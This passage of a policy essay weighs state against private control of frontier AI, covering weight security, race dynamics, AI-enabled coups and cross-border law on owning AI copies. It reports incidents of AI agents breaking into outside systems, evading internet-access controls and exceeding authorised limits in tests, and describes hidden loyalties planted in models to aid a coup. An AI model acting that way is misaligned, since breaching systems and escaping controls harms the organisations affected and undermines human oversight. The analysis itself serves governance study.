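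Forethought adds that a single project would be a more tempting target and might provoke serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought therefore expects merging projects to do more to keep model weights from terrorists and small states than from China. The government could also help several companies with their security, or require them to meet a high standard at their own expense.

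A model's abilities can be copied without stealing the model itself. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six Chinese companies used huge numbers of answers from American models to copy those models' abilities. A state laboratory that sold access to the public would have the same problem. The laboratory could avoid this by keeping its best models to itself, but then far fewer people would benefit from them.

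The need for better security is therefore a strong argument for government help, but not for government ownership. Better security would also slow AI companies down, so they may not pay for it unless their competitors have to as well.

### Would a national project start a race?

Supporters expect a single project to end the race between American companies. There is good evidence that the companies feel this pressure. Inc. Russia reports that Altman told his staff OpenAI could not risk falling behind its rivals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called on 30 November for limits that would apply to everyone. Dario Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, sees this as self-interest, because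 large companies can absorb the cost of such rules and start-ups cannot.

Opponents reply that a national project would make the race more dangerous. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such plans are self-defeating. It accepts the plans' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive.

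If so, China would have strong reason to sabotage an American project or steal its results. If spying worked, the United States would gain little by racing, and if it failed, China would have more reason to attack. A project this large would be hard to keep secret because it uses a great deal of power and equipment. China might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, although players in a game risk much less than governments.

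They illustrate the choice with invented payoffs. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 / 10 | 0 / 2 |
| United States races | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Each country wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. With these numbers, the United States should hold back unless it thinks China is more than 89% likely to race, so it would need only modest trust that China will hold back.

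That result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to winning alone. If winning alone is worth *w* points, the United States should hold back only if the chance that China races is below (10 − *w*)/(11 − *w*). This limit falls to 67% when *w* is 8 and to 33% when it is 9.5. Above 10, racing is always better. A president who feared losing control of superintelligence would choose a low value for *w*, while one confident of controlling it and using it well might choose a value above 10. People therefore disagree about racing largely because they disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control.

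Mutual restraint also needs inspection. Katzke and Futerman think inspection is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful when the most capable models are commercial products that companies train in ordinary data centres. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

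All this counts against racing, whoever owns the laboratories. Whether it also counts against nationalisation depends on how much more threatening a state project would look to China than companies that already work with the Pentagon. The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing already sees state intent behind these companies, because a former director of the National Security Agency joined OpenAI's board and company heads compare their products to nuclear weapons. Nationalisation might therefore change Chinese thinking less than its opponents expect. It would still remove any remaining doubt about state intent, and Forethought predicts that China would respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal model weights.

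A merged project might not be faster than separate companies. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. The same share today would be roughly $150 billion, less than Alphabet alone plans to invest in 2026. The government would have to pool the companies' chips to gain speed, but Forethought thinks bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel the benefit.

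If pooling did give the United States a longer lead, the project could use it to stop and test its systems. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, concede that a government could halt one project more easily than several. But the government might not want to halt it. The United States started the Manhattan Project partly for fear of a German bomb, yet the work continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for that reason.

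### Who would make better safety decisions?

Supporters of state control expect a public owner to stop work sooner than a company would when something goes wrong, because it has no share price to protect. Opponents expect military deadlines to replace commercial ones.

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in an attack that OpenAI's technical report dates to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*, reported renewed calls for regulation and for other ways of testing frontier models. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Inc. Russia reports that models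 from Google and Meta have also entered systems against their safety settings.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed down. Anthropic said in August that it had stopped some riskier training for several weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and OpenAI says it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, another OpenAI agent got around controls on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Ya Libnan reported that Anthropic later postponed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

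OpenAI resumed too soon, since its controls failed again within a month. Still, two companies preparing to sell shares gave up time and revenue when no law forced them to. The record shows that companies will stop after an accident, but it gives little reason to think they will stop before one.

A state owner might have prevented the July break-in by testing the agents on machines with no outside connection, as governments often do with classified work, but a regulator could require a private company to do the same. Once the attack had begun, the main problem was that OpenAI did not recognise that it came from its own agents, and a change of owner alone would not have solved that. Government monitors on the network might have noticed sooner, or they might have missed it because they were looking for foreign hackers.

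If the state had owned OpenAI, the Trump administration would have decided whether to pause after the discovery, and for how long. Its June order against Fable 5 showed it could act quickly, but The Cairo Review describes that order as improvised, with no clear rule about who had the authority to issue it. After the July break-in, the administration chose a voluntary accord with the companies, and Ya Libnan notes that Congress had passed no new laws by the end of November. Under a president so wary of slowing the industry, a state-owned OpenAI might well have paused for less time than the private company did. A more cautious president might have paused it for longer, so whether state control makes advanced AI safer depends partly on who wins elections.

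The public also knows more about the companies than it would about a secret project. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. An employee of a classified laboratory who told a journalist this might go to prison.

The US government kept the Manhattan Project secret even from senior politicians. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about a project factory in Washington State, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. That July about 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition urging him not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had refused published surrender terms, but the petition never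 reached him.

The Manhattan Project's scientists took some dangers seriously. Before the first test, they calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it could not. The physicist Arthur Compton later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. But between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent, and the public did not learn most of their names until the 1990s. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times its predicted force because its designers had misjudged one of its ingredients. The fallout made Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill.

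Outside reviewers might also have missed the error in the bomb design, but they would have been much more likely to object to the injections. The Manhattan Project's record therefore suggests that the people running a secret state programme can be careful about a disaster that would kill them and their staff while neglecting harm to people who cannot complain. Barnett and Scher would want any national project to protect whistleblowers, allow outside checks on its promises and have a plan for stopping. Even then, they doubt that the staff of a rushed project would notice the danger in time.

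### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

Most coups need many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, so either group can stop a coup by refusing. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone inside a laboratory could give a model a hidden loyalty that survived after the army or civil service had adopted it. Or a small group could keep the strongest model for itself and use it to plan the coup, hack opponents and design weapons. The danger exists under private ownership too, since a company's chief executive could plant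 a hidden loyalty or keep the strongest model from others.

Forethought thinks a single AI project would increase the danger of concentrating power. The project could keep its best systems from everyone else without losing customers to a competitor, and fewer independent experts could find a hidden loyalty in its AI systems. The project would also work more closely with the president. Katzke and Futerman add that a project built quickly and in secret would leave no time for public debate about who should control the result.

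More projects also mean more people who might attempt a coup. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leaders of each project have a 2% chance of attempting one. If there is a single project and attempts succeed half the time, the risk of a successful coup is 1%. With five companies, the risk is about 0.5% if the other four can cut the chance of success to 5%, but about 1% if they can only cut it to 10%. The benefit of having several projects therefore depends on how close their abilities are, and one company with a long lead might be nearly as dangerous as a state monopoly.

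The argument's least certain step is that AI could replace enough people. No current system can run a police force or occupy a capital, and robots would have to improve a great deal before one could. Supporters of nationalisation can point out that the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and remained a democracy. In 1948 Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. They stayed with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which a special committee of Congress supervised. But AI could be far more useful than atomic bombs for governing a country, because it could read every citizen's messages.

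Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance is evidence that private ownership can limit how a state uses AI. A state-owned laboratory could not have refused its owner in the same way, though its employees could have resigned or a court might have intervened. The protection was limited, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. Still, an official who needs several companies to cooperate has to persuade or compel each of them.

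Forethought suggests that, as a safeguard, a national project might only train and test models, and be required to share nearly the best ones with private companies that would adapt and sell them. The group doubts that such limits would last, because a government monopoly, unlike a company, would not need to share its models to survive and would do so only as long as its own policy required it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project run jointly by several governments. That could make it harder for one president to take control, provided that no single country had both the machines and the only usable copy of the weights.

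### What would change a fair reader's mind

No Western government has yet built a frontier model in a national project, so comparing state and private control partly means comparing existing companies with a hypothetical state laboratory. The following observations would help with that comparison.

| Observation | It would favour state control if | It would favour private ownership if |
|---|---|---|
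| A theft of weights | Spies took them from a company that met the highest standard a private firm could reach | Spies took them from a classified government system |
| A warning during training | Officials stopped within hours while a company carried on | Officials carried on for military reasons while a company stopped |
| Safety rules | A state project published them and obeyed them when it was behind a rival | A state project kept them secret or waived them |
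| China's response to a takeover | Chinese spending and spying hardly changed | China quickly merged its own laboratories |
| A test for hidden loyalties | Outside experts could examine the state's models | Only the project's own staff could |

A single theft would be weak evidence of whether a company or a government laboratory is more secure, because other thefts may go undetected. It would be better to hire the same team to attack both, and to publish the results once both had fixed the faults. Safety rules need a similar comparison, but an owner's compliance is weak evidence until it requires a sacrifice, such as delaying a release or missing a military deadline.

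Independent audits are the easiest first step. The White House accord already commits its signatories to outside auditors, and Daily Sabah reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. The government already runs advanced models on classified networks. If it let cleared auditors examine those systems by the same standards and publish a summary, that would be the first direct evidence of how carefully a state handles such models. A refusal would be a reason to doubt that it would allow more scrutiny after taking over a whole company.

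## What happens when countries adopt incompatible rules

A country's law on who may own an AI system mostly applies only within its borders, but a copy of the system can run wherever there are suitable chips. Suppose country A nationalises an AI company and makes the company's best model state property. The company had earlier placed a copy in a data centre in country B under an ordinary licence. B now certifies that copy as a system nobody may own. The copy supports itself by checking software for businesses in country C, which has no special law on who may own AI.

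This case is invented, but judges have faced similar problems. They have had to decide who owned sugar that a foreign government had seized, whether an Indian temple could sue in London, and whether a man enslaved in Virginia was still enslaved in England.

### Who owns the copy

A would probably lose in B's courts. A foreign government can usually sue there like any other owner, but B's judges have to apply B's statute, under which the certificate cancels A's title. A could complain to the World Trade Organization that B had failed to protect A's trade secrets, as members must. But B could block a ruling against it by appealing, because the organisation's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

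Courts in C would have to decide which government's acts to respect. American courts follow the act of state doctrine and do not question what a recognised foreign government has done to property in its own territory. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964). In 1960 Cuba seized an American-owned company's sugar at a Cuban port. Cuba and the company then both claimed about $175,000 from the broker who had bought the sugar. The court ruled for Cuba even though the seizure might have broken international law, partly because it thought diplomats could deal with such disputes better than judges.

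If C followed this doctrine, it would accept A's title to every copy that was in A at the time of the takeover. The doctrine would not support A's claim to the copy in B, which was outside A's territory. It might even support B's certificate, which B issued for a copy within its own borders. C could therefore accept both that A owns the copies in A and that nobody owns the one in B.

A would have a stronger case if someone had smuggled the copy out after the takeover. Even then, many courts decide who owns an object by the law of the place where it last changed hands. In 1980 an English judge applied Italian law to Japanese carvings that had been stolen in England, sold in Italy and then brought back to London. Nobody knows whether courts would treat model weights the same way.

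C could also rely on the public-policy exception, which lets a court refuse to apply a foreign law that violates its country's basic values. In 2002 Britain's highest court used it to reject an Iraqi decree that had given ten Kuwaiti airliners to Iraq's state airline. A court in C might similarly refuse to treat a conscious system as property, or a machine as free. In the United States the act of state doctrine limits this exception, but Congress can change the result. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2024), soon after the sugar ruling Congress passed a law requiring courts to apply international law to such seizures, and the company's owners eventually got the money.

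### What C has to recognise

No worldwide treaty obliges C to recognise the certified copy as a legal person. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) drafted one for ordinary companies, associations and foundations, the *Convention Concerning the Recognition of the Legal Personality of Foreign Companies* (1956). It would have let a body registered in one member country sue, own property and make contracts in the others. But a host country could have refused the body rights that similar local bodies lacked, decided whether it could do business there permanently, and set the treaty aside on grounds of public policy. Even with these exceptions, the treaty never took effect. It needed five ratifications, and *Convention concerning the recognition of the legal personality of foreign companies*, in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, lists only three, from the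 Netherlands, Belgium and France.

Most countries recognise companies formed under other countries' rules. US states generally require such a company only to register, name a local agent who can receive lawsuits, and pay a fee (LoPucki, 2018, *Algorithmic Entities*). In the European Union, the 1999 Centros ruling let a company registered in Britain do all its business in Denmark, even though it had avoided Denmark's stricter rules on start-up capital.

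An Indian temple may be a closer precedent for a certified AI system than a company is. In 1991 an English appeal court let the temple claim a stolen bronze statue through a human representative. The temple was a legal person in India, though it could not have been one under English law. C could likewise let the copy's guardian sue for an unpaid bill without deciding whether anyone may own the copy.

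Places that ban AI personhood might refuse even that. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* would forbid any government body, presumably including the state's courts, to recognise AI as a legal person. But the state bans already in force do not clearly stop AI from running a company. The copy could therefore trade through an ordinary company registered in B, and even a country with a ban might have to recognise that company.

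### A bill and an accident

Suppose a hospital group in C owes $1 million for the copy's work, and both A and the copy's guardian demand the money. American cigar importers had the same problem after Cuba took over their suppliers. The U.S. Supreme Court later described how both the former owners and the managers Cuba had appointed claimed payment. In many countries the hospital group could pay the money into court and leave the claimants to argue over it.

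Suppose the copy misses a flaw and the hospital group loses $5 million. The group would normally sue under whichever law its contract names. Patients whose records leaked have no contract with the copy, so they would usually rely on the law of C, where the harm occurred. But if the copy's savings and insurance are in B, the patients may need a court in B to enforce any judgment they win.

A would be a richer defendant, though states have some immunity from foreign lawsuits. A would also struggle to claim the copy's earnings as its owner while denying any responsibility for the damage.

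| Question | Likely answer in A | Likely answer in B | Likely answer in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copy in B? | The state of A | Nobody | Nobody, unless someone smuggled it out of A or C's public policy forbids that answer |
| Can the copy sue a customer? | No | Yes, perhaps through its guardian | Yes if it trades through a company; otherwise uncertain |
| Who gets the $1 million? | The state of A | The copy | The copy or its company, if C accepts B's certificate |
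| Who pays for the $5 million loss? | The copy's operators in B | The copy and its insurer | The copy and its insurer, as far as victims can collect |

### What A can enforce

If A is as powerful as the United States, it may be able to put the copy out of business by stopping the sale of new chips to B, even if it loses every lawsuit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the countries that control the chip supply could withhold advanced chips from any "compute haven" that refused to regulate AI. This would work slowly, because the chips already in B would keep running, and the copy could rent computing elsewhere.

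Pressure on payments would work faster. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States $8.9 billion for handling transactions that broke American sanctions, and few banks would risk such a penalty to serve one AI system. C could forbid its banks to obey A, just as the EU in 1996 forbade European companies to comply with an American law allowing lawsuits against anyone who "traffics" in property Cuba had seized. But when the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the Belgian payment network SWIFT cut off Iranian banks despite the EU's opposition.

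If B's law says that nobody can own the copy, that might give it some protection from A's sanctions. In 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction parts of Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of digital money. The sanctions law covered foreign property, and the court found that nobody could own code that nobody could change or control. But if B also made the copy a legal person, A might be able to sanction it by name.

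Export controls could stop companies in A from repairing or updating the copy, but could not bring it back. A small country would have even less power, and might only be able to prosecute people it could arrest.

### Foreign shareholders in a nationalised company

Country A's takeover would also hurt the company's foreign shareholders. Without a treaty, they would have little protection under international law. In 1970, for example, the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium bring a claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that had lost its business in Spain.

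Investment treaties partly fill this gap. Most of them protect shares as an investment, so the treaty may apply whether the state takes the shares or the company's model weights. A typical treaty permits expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination, under fair procedures and with full compensation. It also lets the investor take the government to international arbitration.

Protection depends heavily on the investor's nationality. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, has invested in Anthropic, and Singapore's trade agreement with the United States lets investors start arbitration against the host government themselves. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, is covered by a 1953 treaty that requires just compensation, but only the Japanese government could bring a case under it. MGX, another OpenAI investor, is based in the United Arab Emirates, which has no investment treaty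 with the United States. All three could probably still claim under the US Constitution, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1931 that the right to just compensation extends to foreigners whose countries are at peace with the United States.

Suppose foreigners own a tenth of a company worth $1.4 trillion, and the government nationalises it at half the market price. The foreign owners would lose $70 billion. The largest known award in such a case, about $50 billion in 2014, went to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Russia has not paid it.

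A government could also plead national security. Singapore's agreement lets each side take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security. In 2016 arbitrators decided that India had to compensate foreign investors for only about 40% of the satellite spectrum it had taken back, because it needed the rest for security. A state that took over an AI company for defence might therefore owe less if it could show which part of the business the military needed. Investors who won full compensation would still not get access to the model.

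### Do lenient jurisdictions win?

B may have certified the copy partly to attract business. Argentina has a similar motive for its bill on automated companies. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* quotes an official who hopes developers will choose to register there.

LoPucki expects this kind of competition to defeat any attempt to keep humans in charge of companies. He thinks companies that can choose their regulators will end up with "no meaningful regulation at all".

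Delaware, with about a million residents, has attracted more than two million registered businesses, including about two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies. Leniency is only part of the explanation, because companies also value its specialised court and predictable case law. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Daines, 2001) found that Delaware companies were worth about 5% more than similar ones between 1981 and 1996. *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian, 2004) found no such advantage in later years. Neither result suggests that investors suffered, but share prices are a poor measure of harm to people outside the company. Competition can still weaken the rules. In 2025, after Tesla had moved its registration to Texas, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner.

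Europe provides a clearer example of falling standards. After the Centros ruling, tens of thousands of German businesses registered in Britain, which did not have Germany's €25,000 minimum capital requirement. In 2008 Germany created a type of company that needs only €1 of capital.

Ships can fly the flag of a country with which their owners have no other connection. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register nearly half the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. Even so, large ships have become safer. The insurer Allianz counts more than 200 lost each year in the early 1990s but only 26 in 2023. Better technology explains part of the improvement, but ports also inspect foreign ships and can detain unsafe ones whatever flag they fly. Crews have gained less. The International Transport Workers' Federation counted more than 3,000 seafarers whom shipowners had abandoned in 2024,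 often without wages.

The Marshall Islands has also let blockchain organisations register as limited liability companies since 2022. Registrations appear to number in the hundreds, so a permissive law does not guarantee that many organisations will register. Few other countries have copied the law, and there is little evidence yet that it has lowered standards elsewhere.

These cases suggest that lenient places can attract registrations, but LoPucki's conclusion is too pessimistic where customers' countries impose their own rules. He acknowledges that a government can seize a foreign company's local assets or require it to follow local rules to do business there, but says governments rarely use these powers against companies' internal arrangements. Ports routinely use similar powers over ships. C could require any AI-run business that sells there to carry insurance, wherever it is registered.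 Enforcement would be harder than in a port because software does not have to physically enter C, but C could still act against local customers, payment firms and cloud providers.

### Property in one place, free in another

The closest precedent for the dispute between A and B comes from slavery. James Somerset, whom Charles Stewart had bought in Virginia and brought to England, ran away in 1771. Stewart's men caught him and put him on a ship bound for Jamaica, to be sold there. In 1772 the judge, Lord Mansfield, ordered his release. He ruled that slavery was "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", according to House Divided's *Somerset v. Stewart*, and England had no such law. By the same reasoning, a court in C might rule that A's ownership of a conscious system depends on A's statute and has no force outside A.

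According to Lincoln's Inn, one of London's societies of barristers, the judgment decided only whether someone could detain an enslaved person in England and send him back to the plantations. People later believed it had settled more. In 1827 another English judge held that Grace, who had lived in England, became enslaved again when she returned to Antigua. A certified copy might similarly lose its freedom if it moved to servers in A.

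The United States tried to prevent conflicts between free and slave states by requiring states to return people who had escaped slavery. The Constitution imposed this duty, and Congress passed laws to enforce it in 1793 and 1850. Many northern states forbade their officials to help, and some tried to guarantee accused people a jury trial. The 1850 law denied them a jury and paid the official who heard the case $10 for sending someone back to slavery and $5 for releasing them. When South Carolina left the Union in 1860, it listed the northern states' refusal to return people among its reasons. A treaty that made a country hand over AI systems it regarded as free might cause similar resistance.

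Countries usually had no duty to return people who had escaped slavery in another country. In 1841 enslaved people seized the American ship *Creole* and sailed it to the Bahamas, where Britain had abolished slavery. The British authorities freed more than 120 of them and sent nobody back. More than a decade later, an arbitrator ordered Britain to pay the American owners $110,330. Country B could settle with country A in the same way, by paying for the AI copy and keeping it free, though supporters of AI rights might object to paying an owner at all.

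The comparison has serious limits. Enslaved people were human beings whose owners denied them rights they plainly had, while nobody knows whether any AI system has interests of its own. Somerset could be in only one place, but country A can keep using its copies of the model while another runs in country B. Country A may also want the copy back because it is dangerous, a reason unrelated to ownership. If the system has no interests, the dispute is more like the one over the seized sugar than Somerset's case.

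### Mutual recognition

Countries could agree in advance to recognise each other's AI-run companies and certified systems. Customers in country C would then know whom they were dealing with, and the copy would not need a different legal status in each market.

Centros shows the main disadvantage. If C had to accept whatever B registered, B's standards would in practice become C's, and developers would choose the country where registration was easiest. The failure of the 1956 treaty also suggests that governments are wary of promising such recognition even for ordinary companies.

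A narrower agreement would be more realistic. Each country would let foreign AI-run entities sue, be sued and make contracts, but could still hold that they can be owned. This would settle the hospital group's unpaid bill but not the dispute between A and B.

### A treaty on minimum liability

Countries that disagree about an AI system's legal status might still agree to compensate the people it harms. Oil shipping offers a model. Under a 1969 convention and its later amendments, a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or similar security for pollution damage. Member countries demand proof from ships entering their ports, even if the country where the ship is registered never joined. Oil importers finance a separate fund that pays when the shipowner's cover runs out.

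An AI treaty could require, say, $5 million of insurance for a small automated business and much more for one that worked on power grids. Country C would turn away suppliers without a certificate of insurance, so Country B could not win business just by allowing uninsured companies.

Insurers know far less about autonomous AI than about oil spills, so cover may be hard to get. The oil convention also caps what shipowners must pay, and a similar cap on AI liability could leave victims of a catastrophe compensated for only a small fraction of their losses. The treaty would not stop A from claiming the copy. Still, it requires the least agreement about ownership or consciousness, and C could adopt the same insurance rule on its own.

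### Joint ownership by allied states

Countries that owned a model together would have less reason to fight over it. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies that would build the largest training centres and train frontier models. The allies would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and contribute chips, energy and researchers. Licensed bodies in each country might receive the models' weights under close monitoring, much as nuclear power stations receive fuel from a central enrichment plant.

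Belfield compares this partnership with private companies and a purely national project. In his judgment, it ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. He expects the United States to make the final decisions, while allies could complain or leave but would have no formal vote. An ally might therefore pay for the model but have little control over it.

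Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, gave US allies both material benefits and a say in decisions. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies set it up in 1964, two years after Congress committed the country to the idea. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to technical information. Votes followed expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. Its share could fall no lower than 50.5% as new members joined, so it always had a veto. Important decisions also needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. On some matters this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so Europe could not block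 those decisions indefinitely.

Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40%. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Copying Intelsat's voting formula for AI would not work. Almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were American in 2025, and about 15% were Chinese. If votes were allocated by share of clusters and China stayed out, the United States would have about 88% of the votes. All the other members together would fall just short of the extra 12.5% needed for important decisions, so none could pass. Members would have to negotiate different shares. America's allies would have some leverage, because American developers depend on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, whereas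 in 1964 the United States had hardly needed its allies' satellite technology.

Military secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Armed forces built separate satellites for classified messages, but a single AI model might both write advertisements and plan cyberattacks, so the US government may not want to share it. Each additional member also gives spies another target. Belfield would address this by keeping the machines in the United States under American security. That would protect the model's weights better, but it would also let a future president cut off the allies.

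Joint ownership would also not bind countries outside the group, such as B. The group could try to stop anyone else from developing such models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a legal or de facto monopoly while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. But a monopoly would concentrate power, and other countries would have to accept it or face pressure over chips. Even within the group, members would have to settle in the treaty whether one of them could certify its copy as non-ownable, because otherwise one government could free a system that the others had paid for.
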